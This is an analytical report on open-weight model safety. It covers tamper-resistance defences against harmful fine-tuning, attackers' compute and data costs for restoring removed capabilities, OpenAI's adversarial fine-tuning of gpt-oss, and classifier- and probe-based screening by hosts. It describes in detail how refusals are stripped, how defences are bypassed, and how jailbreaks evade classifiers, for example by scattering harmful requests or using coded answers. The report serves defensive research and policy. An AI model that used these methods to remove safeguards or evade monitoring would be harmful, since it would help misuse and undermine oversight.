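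All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on each. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88. A defence called CRL, which trains the model to separate its internal signals for harmful and harmless text, reached 0.87. TAR reduced the score to about 0.76, the clearest improvement among the five. But the TAR model answered only 18 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. An attacker who broke TAR would have a compliant but much less capable assistant, and honest users would also have a less capable one.

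Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models for which they give the comparison. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent without preventing the attacks. Preliminary tests on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion weights suggested that larger models are just as easy to tamper with.

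The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful examples in the data. Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. A tuned version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned defences failed against the full-strength attack, with harmfulness scores of at least 0.82. The weaker attack resembles a business fine-tuning a model on its own data without noticing a few bad examples.

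Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the whole course of an attack instead of its result. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails is harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Their score, the tamper resistance integral, is

TRI = ∫₀¹ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) d*t*

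where *t* is the share of the attack completed, *S* is the model's error rate on the WMDP biology questions, and *C* is its average score on three general tests. Multiplying the two at each moment means that a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time.

| Rank | Model | Added defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
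| 3 | Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal signals while teaching it to behave safely, performed best of the three defences, but its lead over the undefended Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.005. Each test had just 100 questions, so that difference could easily be chance, and the two models come from different Llama versions.

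TAR's last place depends on how one scores a broken model. Averaged over the attack, it got 91.7 per cent of the dangerous questions wrong, but it got only 14.4 per cent of the general questions right, which is worse than guessing. Its designers would call this a success, because an attacker needs a working model and is responsible for preserving its abilities. Dahlgren and Muhamed's formula scores the same collapse as a failure. The designers' view makes sense for someone worried only about misuse. But Hossain and colleagues found that TAR had damaged the model before any attack, so honest users get a worse model too.

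### Longer attacks and stronger training

Most of these experiments stop after a number of steps chosen by the researchers, but a real attacker can keep going. Zloczower and colleagues tested this by applying six defences to four models and fine-tuning each defended model for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 on the harmfulness scale, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

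The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness on Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model was much less capable than the original even before the attack, scoring 42.5 per cent on general tests instead of 66.4. Some other runs produced a model that was harmful but also less capable. No run was repeated, so the exact figures could change, but a consistent rise across 72 runs is unlikely to be luck.

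One response is to simulate longer attacks during training. TAR simulates a new attack for every change to the starting weights, so making the attacks five times longer makes this part of the training about five times more expensive. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which uses each simulated attack many times. It runs an attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model for up to 1,000 steps to minimise

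α × *L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × *L*(θ)

*L* is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests. The left-hand term measures *L* after the attack's change has been added to the weights, and the right-hand term measures it without that change. With α at 0.5, the two terms count equally. Fifteen rounds of attack and defence took about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long with the two stages running in parallel.

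The researchers then attacked a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps, more than six times as long as the simulated attacks, using 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Harmful requests succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time with PATCHER and 56.0 per cent with ordinary safety training. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, at 91.2 per cent.

PATCHER's advantage shrank when the attacker's data came from a different source than the simulated attacks used. The attack success rate was 37.1 per cent with one such dataset and 71.4 per cent with another, barely below the 76.1 per cent for ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples, and simulating attacks much longer than 300 steps brought little further benefit. Since an attacker chooses the data after seeing the model, 71.4 per cent is a better guide to security than 18.2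 per cent.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning can fail against other kinds of tampering that take fewer resources and involve no training.

### Whether there is a limit

Some researchers had considered strong tamper resistance impossible, and Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR as evidence that progress was possible. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that a determined attacker with unlimited resources will defeat any safeguard. They disagree about whether a safeguard can make an attack require enough resources to make a practical difference.

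One argument against these safeguards is that the developer has to settle on a defence before release, while the attacker can study the published weights before choosing an attack. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a developer cannot overcome this disadvantage by training for longer, because the attacker can always choose a longer attack than the one the developer prepared for.

Rosati and colleagues add a formal result. They treat these defences as attempts to slow down fine-tuning, and start from a standard bound in optimisation theory. Under the usual assumptions, the number of steps needed to guarantee that training gets close to a solution grows in proportion to

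(*L* × *d*)² ÷ ε²

In this formula, *L* measures how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change, *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε is how close the attacker needs to get. A defender is unlikely to be able to increase *d* much, because a pretrained model is already close to solutions for most tasks. Increasing *L* is more promising. Where the loss curves sharply, large updates overshoot and wreck the model, so the attacker has to take tiny steps.

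They built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It greatly increases how strongly a few layers of the model can amplify their input, and adds layers that cancel the effect so that the model's answers stay the same. Applying it to the smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds and requires no training. With a large enough amplification, ordinary fine-tuning destroyed the model at every learning rate they tried, while the defence itself changed the model's general scores by no more than about one percentage point.

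But they also proved that a knowledgeable attacker can get around SpecDef and every other defence of this type. An attacker who trains a model *k* times as large can reduce an amplification factor of *M* to *M*^(1/*k*). Doubling the model's size, for example, reduces an amplification of 10,000 to 100. If the defender squares the amplification to 100 million, the attacker needs a model four times the original size to get back to 100. The attacker's cost rises only in proportion to model size, so squaring the amplification only doubles it.

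The theorem covers only methods that work by slowing down training, so it does not rule out all tamper resistance. It also shows only that an attacker can recover the training speed of an unprotected model. If the model never learned the dangerous material, for example because it was filtered out of the training data, an attacker training at full speed still has to teach it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future work should look for methods that don't rely on slowing down fine-tuning.

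Those who defend this research reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and describe it as a supplement to other defences. They add that developers are expected under American law to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a safeguard could help them meet that standard even if some attackers defeat it. Qi and colleagues agree that a defence may make attacks harder without providing security in the worst case. Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction, and think their own method could help prevent accidental misuse.

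This reply is reasonable, but delay is less useful for a model than for a safe. A safe that lasts 15 minutes is useful in a building where a guard comes round every ten, whereas nobody interrupts an attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home. The delay helps only if the attacker runs out of money, skill or patience, or if the capability stops being dangerous in the meantime. A defence also has to stop everyone who is able and willing to publish a modified model. The defences tested so far do not come close to that, at least not without making the model much worse for honest users.

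### For a model that is already public

Anyone with the weights and some computing power can apply these methods to an existing model. TAR, for example, started from a model that Meta had already released and used eight data-centre chips. But however hard the repair is to undo, attackers can avoid it by using the original model while that is still free to download.

Many current methods would also discourage honest owners from switching to the repaired model. A company that uses a model for programming will not accept a version whose programming score has fallen by more than half. SpecDef leaves the model's abilities intact but obstructs all fine-tuning, harmless or not, so a university could no longer adapt the repaired model to a neglected language.

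Tamper resistance is more promising for a stolen model that few people have, or for a developer's next release. For a model already in wide circulation, it mainly helps to prevent accidents. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning raised the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness to 0.35, but the version with CRL reached only 0.26 and was about as capable. Even this modest resistance could help a customer chatbot keep its refusals when a company retrains it. The developer would still have to test each method against harmless fine-tuning. RepNoise withstood some deliberate attacks in its designers' tests, but Qi and colleagues largely restored the protected model's harmful answers by fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples.

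## What it costs to recover a removed capability

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, but to run those steps an attacker has to rent chips, find suitable training material, and either know how to run the training or hire someone who does. The recovered model may also be worse at everything except the dangerous capability. These four burdens (computing, data, skill and lost general ability) vary independently, so a safeguard can impose little of one and a lot of another.

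### From training steps to dollars

The amount of text that a model processes during fine-tuning is

tokens = steps × passages per step × tokens per passage

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 16 passages at a time, with up to 2,048 tokens in each. They counted 305 million tokens, out of a possible 328 million. The training took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip hours. At $2 per chip hour, the price Anthropic assumed for GLM-5.3, this comes to about $68.

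The cost for another model depends mainly on how many weights it uses for each token, known as its active weights:

chip hours = 34 × (tokens ÷ 305 million) × (active weights ÷ 6.9 billion) × overhead

O'Brien and colleagues' models use all 6.9 billion of their weights for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model of this kind that uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion weights for each token. The table compares it with O'Brien and colleagues' models.

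| Steps | Tokens | Small model (6.9 billion weights) | Beam (501.3 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 million | 1.8 chip hours, $4 | 19 chip hours, $37 |
| 2,000 | 66 million | 7.3 chip hours, $15 | 74 chip hours, $149 |
| 10,000 | 328 million | 37 chip hours, $73 | 372 chip hours, $743 |

These rough estimates assume that computing grows in proportion to tokens and active weights, that both models train on full passages of the same length, 16 at a time, and that each run works the first time. They leave out wages and data costs. The overhead is 1 for the small model and 3 for Beam, which is a guess at the time lost when many chips exchange results. Retraining all of Beam's weights would take about 8,000 gigabytes of memory, at a typical 16 bytes per weight. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the attacker would need 57 chips, or 64 if they come in servers of eight. On 64 chips, the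 longest run would take about six hours.

Casper and colleagues warned that even if a model resists thousands of training steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome that resistance. The estimates for the small model are also in the tens of dollars, but the work would take closer to hours on two chips. On eight chips, 2,000 steps would take less than an hour. Recovering a capability in Beam would cost hundreds of dollars. The cost would be higher for a large model that uses every weight for every token. With the same overhead, 10,000 steps on Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $13,000. Even if the true costs were ten times these estimates, organised criminals could still afford most of them.

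A safeguard that lasts for 1,000 steps instead of 100 therefore adds very little to an attacker's computing bill. Few realistic attackers could afford 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000, according to earlier advice on testing AI defences cited by Zloczower and colleagues.

But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still substantially resisted the attack after $68 of training, so $68 is a lower limit on the cost of full recovery. An attacker could pay for a hundred times as much computing, but training that much longer on the same papers would probably bring diminishing returns. To go much further, the attacker would need more text.

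### Skill and damage to the model

A first attempt at fine-tuning often fails, and it takes experience to see why. Anthropic used almost four times as many chip hours on GLM-5.3 as it thought a practised team would need, which gives a rough idea of how much computing time experience can save. Someone without experience can try many settings and keep the best result. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack in TamperBench, and 40 runs of 500 steps on Beam would cost about $1,500.

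Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users run what other people have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server, and professional teams can retrain all of a model's weights. The best-resourced attackers have money, private data and expertise comparable to a developer's own. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models mainly increase the risk from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing and skill. By the estimates above, skill is a greater obstacle than computing, since using 64 chips for six hours costs less than $800. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer chips, and O'Brien and colleagues used such a method in two of their four attacks. If one skilled person publishes a modified model, others don't need the skill to modify it themselves.

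The attacker also needs a model that still works. Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each of their attacks, to show what an attacker would have after different amounts of training. An attacker can make the same measurements, save a copy of the model at each point, and keep the one with the best combination of harmfulness and ability. Even if the model is useless by the end of a run, an earlier copy may still be usable.

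### Whether data is the real obstacle

Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for training data hinders recovery. This seems to depend on how the developer removed the capability.

Attackers need almost no special material to undo refusals and most unlearning. A little harmless text is often enough, and Tse and colleagues note that attackers who want harmful examples can get the model to write them.

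Harmless Wikipedia text, however, did nothing to restore knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had never learned, and mixing it into the dangerous material did not make the attack more effective. The dangerous material was a set of 24,453 documents that other researchers had already collected and that people have to register to download. The documents are scientific texts, so a determined attacker could build a similar collection. But choosing the right papers takes some knowledge of the subject, which many of the people who would want such a model lack.

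Practical laboratory experience is even harder to collect, because much of it has never been written down. To test for it, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to describe procedures they had used that nobody could find online. An attacker who wanted to teach it to a model would have to have that experience or recruit people who do.

In cybersecurity, a model can practise on tasks that a computer checks, so it can learn without expert text. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 this way. Public hacking competitions supply many such tasks, but these are easier and tidier than real break-ins. When OpenAI built a training set from them, the set had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

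### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, more than a thousand times as many as the longest Beam run in the table above.

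OpenAI made three altered versions of the larger model and released none of them. It trained the first only to stop refusing. That version's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general science scores held up. OpenAI trained the second to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser, using public question sets, OpenAI's own data, and laboratory procedures in which the model had to find errors that another model had inserted. It trained the third on 264 hacking-competition challenges.

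OpenAI used four tests to compare the biology version with a non-refusing version of its closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

| Test | What the model has to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions about know-how that is rarely written down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
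| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | About equal to all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did well on written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training on that task.

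Training for cyberattacks achieved very little. Scores on professional-level competition challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network break-ins without hints. The altered gpt-oss mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of software, but would risk detection on a live system.

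OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious concern. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Expensive specialist training added little, which is reassuring about wealthy attackers. But the two steps that helped most are the cheap ones, so attackers with less money could take them too.

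The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it was, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the others. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were small, their software for directing the model was simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out.

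OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology-related text in gpt-oss's pretraining data. But once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The filtering therefore seems to have achieved little, and an attacker might gain little by reversing it. Casper and colleagues compare this with the much stronger results in *Deep Ignorance* and suggest that how well filtering works may depend on how thoroughly a developer does it.

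### What critics said, and who has followed

METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. METR was only partly satisfied with the response to the sixth, a request for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can see the scores but can't check whether they justify the conclusion.

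The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, or what might happen if someone with more resources than the assumed attacker improved it. METR's example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's statement before publication and had it remove one reference to a confidential draft. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

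In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, used its own internal framework, and made the release decision without outside oversight. METR's review only partly addresses the last objection, because METR could advise OpenAI but not stop the release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

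Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release, and their August version repeats this. Thinking Machines has also published tests of its Inkling models after fine-tuning them to comply with harmful requests. The Swiss developers of Apertus take a similar but simpler approach. When they assess deliberate misuse, they test each release candidate in five languages alongside a version without refusals (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). This can reveal dangerous knowledge the model already has, but not what an attacker could add through further training. They also give early access to outside evaluators, including a Swiss government laboratory that specialises in chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

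In its November 2026 report on Beam, Reflection describes biology tests run at the model's recommended settings. Three of the four knowledge tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so the scores may understate what Beam knows. That same month, Tse and colleagues called testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. Three of them work at Z.ai, which had published GLM-5.3's weights in August.

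### A recovered score and real help

Most of these experiments measure recovery with multiple-choice questions, and a model can regain a good score without regaining much knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested models without showing the options together. Altering the filtered models' internal signals raised their multiple-choice scores but did not help on this second test. The researchers suspect that the models had become better at taking multiple-choice tests without learning any biology.

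A model can have real knowledge without being of practical help. Beam answered 48.5 per cent of the questions on a molecular biology test, well above the 33 per cent reported for human experts on questions in their own fields. Reflection warns that such a score does not establish whether a model can complete laboratory work or make its user any better at it. An attacker must also obtain materials, carry out the work and notice mistakes, and a confident wrong answer could set the project back.

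Studies with human participants come closer to measuring practical help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 people without specialist knowledge used an AI model to help them write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 experts assessed the plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measured experts' judgments of them, not whether they would have worked. The developer then changed the model's training and updated its content filter, and in follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded the study's danger thresholds. If the weights had been public, users could have run the model without the filter.

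A recovered score is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has gained much, but better evidence against the safeguard, because a developer who claims to have removed some knowledge has to explain why the model can answer the questions again.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

An attacker can also skip training and give the model documents that contain the knowledge it lacks. Modern models accept long inputs. Beam, for example, accepts up to a million tokens, enough for roughly 160 documents of the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' collection.

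To test this approach, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. This shows that a model can use dangerous information it never learned in training, but the test was easy by design, since each question came with the one passage that answered it. An attacker would have to find the right documents among thousands, combine them and notice where they disagree.

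O'Brien and colleagues note that people can search the web themselves, so a model that merely repeats what it finds may add little. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for answers in their own field better than non-experts do. The same may be true of models, in which case filtering would still make a model with a search tool less useful to an attacker. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

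The gpt-oss experiments suggest that the value of search depends on the task. A browser helped considerably with biology questions. In the hacking challenges, the model did not try to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Search helps most when the model lacks a published fact, and much less when it has to carry out a long task without losing track of what it is doing.

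### Improving an old model with new methods

Tests before release can cover only the methods known at the time. Researchers may later find ways to get more capability from the same weights, which Casper and colleagues call a capability overhang. They cite Muennighoff and others, who showed in early 2025 that fine-tuning an ordinary model on about 1,000 examples of long, step-by-step reasoning could make it a much better reasoner. DeepSeek had just done something similar on a larger scale by training existing models on R1's output.

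Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before anyone had shown that such a small set of examples was enough, so it could not have included the method in its tests before release. It also could not withdraw the model once the method appeared. If each of the 1,000 examples is 10,000 tokens long and the model trains on the whole set five times, it processes 50 million tokens. By the earlier formula, with the same threefold overhead, that takes about 980 chip hours and costs about $2,000.

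Wallace and colleagues observe that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge of the world than on reasoning. Training that improves reasoning does not supply missing facts, so it would help a model that never learned the relevant biology less than one that had only learned to refuse. The gains are likely to be larger in programming and cybersecurity, where gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed its time and tools badly. Later training methods and better software for directing a model could correct such weaknesses without any new information about hacking.

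An attacker would do this work only if the old model were the cheapest way to get the capability. By the time someone could turn Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model for $2,000, DeepSeek-R1 was already available for free and cost much less to run.

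## Serving the model only through monitored hosts

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home alerts nobody, but many people who use open-weight models never download them. They send requests to a hosting company, which runs the model on its own servers and returns the answers. The company can screen everything its customers send and receive, even if the model would answer any request. Good screening has become cheap to run and hard to defeat, but customers who dislike it can move to another host or run the model themselves.

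### What a host can control

Suppose a company hosts a model that never refuses. The company can still intervene at several points:

1. When a customer opens an account, the host can ask for a name, a payment card, proof of identity, or evidence that the customer works for a laboratory or security firm.
2. When a request arrives, a classifier can estimate how likely it is to be harmful and block it before it reaches the model.
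3. While the model writes its answer, a classifier can check the text and stop it partway through.
4. Afterwards, software can look for patterns across conversations, such as a customer who asks about a different stage of the same attack each day, or 50 accounts that use the same odd wording.
5. If the host finds such a pattern, it can limit the customer's requests, suspend the account or call the police.

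Identity checks help when classifiers alone can't determine why a user sent a request. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells public-sector customers that its safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need. For example, a police analyst who pastes in a threatening letter sends the same words as the person who wrote it. If the host knows who the analyst is, it can apply looser filters to the analyst's requests.

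The host also decides which settings customers can change. Someone with the weights can write the opening of the model's answer, alter its internal signals or retrain it. A host can withhold all three options, so that an attacker can only send the model text. This would let a company hosting GLM-5.3 block two of the three techniques that Anthropic used against the model.

### How the classifiers work

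*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. Anthropic starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that doesn't refuse requests then writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks. Anthropic then fine-tunes smaller language models to tell the permitted examples from the forbidden ones. To cover a new danger, Anthropic changes the rules and generates new examples.

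The classifier that checks answers has to work before the answer is complete, because by then the user would have read it. After each token *t*, it gives a probability *p*ₜ that the full answer will be harmful. In training, *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and the main part of the loss is

loss = −Σₜ [*y* × ln *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *p*ₜ)]

The loss is low when *p*ₜ stays high throughout harmful answers and low throughout harmless ones. In use, the host stops the answer as soon as *p*ₜ passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

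Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most questions on a dangerous subject. By Anthropic's estimate, the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One tester seemed to have succeeded, but Anthropic then found a bug in the surrounding software that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

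The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic trained a lighter version. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14 per cent without them. Most of the protection therefore came from outside the model's weights. With the classifiers, the service refused an additional 0.38 per cent of real customers' requests, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing.

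### Making screening cheaper

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in these classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. Such tricks also made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent, and another reduced it to 32.3 per cent. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find tricks that weaken the model less.

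Anthropic responded by having one classifier read the question and answer together. This worked better but took 50 per cent more computing power, so the researchers added a lighter first check that reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags are checked again rather than refused immediately.

The first check that takes the least computation is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal signals the model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

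A harmful answer and a harmless one may start with the same sentences, so a probe trained with the loss above would learn to rate both openings as suspicious. The researchers avoided this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens and giving most weight in training to the passages that looked most harmful.

Because a probe reads the model's internal signals, only the company running the model can use one. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model has access to those signals, so hosts of GLM or Kimi can use probes just as Anthropic can.

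The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack method got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
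| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then expensive classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest system refused only 0.05 per cent of requests. If the oldest system added about as much computing as the one Sharma and colleagues tested, the newest adds less than 1 per cent. The extra computing is therefore no longer a good reason for a host to go without screening.

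The evidence that the newest system is the hardest to break is weaker. If it had been as easy to break as the oldest, testers making 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but about 12 per cent of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Experts outside the paid testing programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. All of these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction. They did not cover cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart.

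### One model with two sets of safeguards

Much of a model's safety can come from safeguards outside its weights. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when a classifier detects a Fable 5 request about hacking, most topics in biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 doesn't have these restrictions on cybersecurity.

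Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive hacking with the classifiers set to block requests outright, and the model made no progress on any of the tests. These tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers. With the restrictions lifted, the same weights had what Anthropic calls the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. The company also planned a third configuration for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry restrictions off and the cybersecurity ones on. Anthropic could offer all three without training a separate model for each.

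This broader screening affects more harmless use. In early data, the older model took over in just under 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent in the table, because one session may contain many requests. But Anthropic acknowledges that it made the classifiers stricter than it would like to release the model sooner.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers found the narrower workaround that led the US government to order access suspended. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it notices them before anyone uses them widely. It therefore keeps all traffic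 to the two models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

The arrangement depends on keeping the weights private. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not publish one without publishing the other.

### Filters on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

A company that hosts a released model can add its own filters, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it had put the model through automated tests and security reviews before adding it to its cloud catalogue. It turned content filtering on by default but let customers opt out.

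Filtering cannot make up for everything a model does badly. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, a catalogue entry for a later version, warns that the model scored low on safety and jailbreak tests. It adds that the model's written reasoning may be more harmful than its final answer, so apps that display the reasoning should check it too. PointGuard AI's *Azure Guardrails for DeepSeek R1* reports tests of the hosted model with and without the filters, and concludes that the filters help but leave the model too risky for business use. PointGuard AI sells security testing, so it benefits when customers think the built-in filters are inadequate.

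By 2026, the safeguards on a hosted Kimi model depended on how a customer bought it, even within Microsoft's catalogue. Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a model that Microsoft sells directly, with classifiers that check requests and answers by default. Customers can adjust these filters but must follow a code of conduct. Microsoft's customers use the much larger Kimi K3 through Fireworks AI, which specialises in hosting open models. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* calls this a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems.

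Microsoft's *Enable Fireworks models* sets out the terms for a preview of this service, which included GLM-5 and several Kimi models. A default filter applied unless the customer chose another. Microsoft did not evaluate the safety of these models and made customers solely responsible for doing so. By contrast, davevoutila (2026) says in *Announcing Fireworks AI on Microsoft Foundry* that Microsoft assesses the safety of the models it sells directly.

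Customers could also upload their own modified versions of Kimi and GLM models to the service. This is useful to a company that has fine-tuned a model for its work, but a customer could also upload a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. Any protection would then have to come from the host's filters and account rules.

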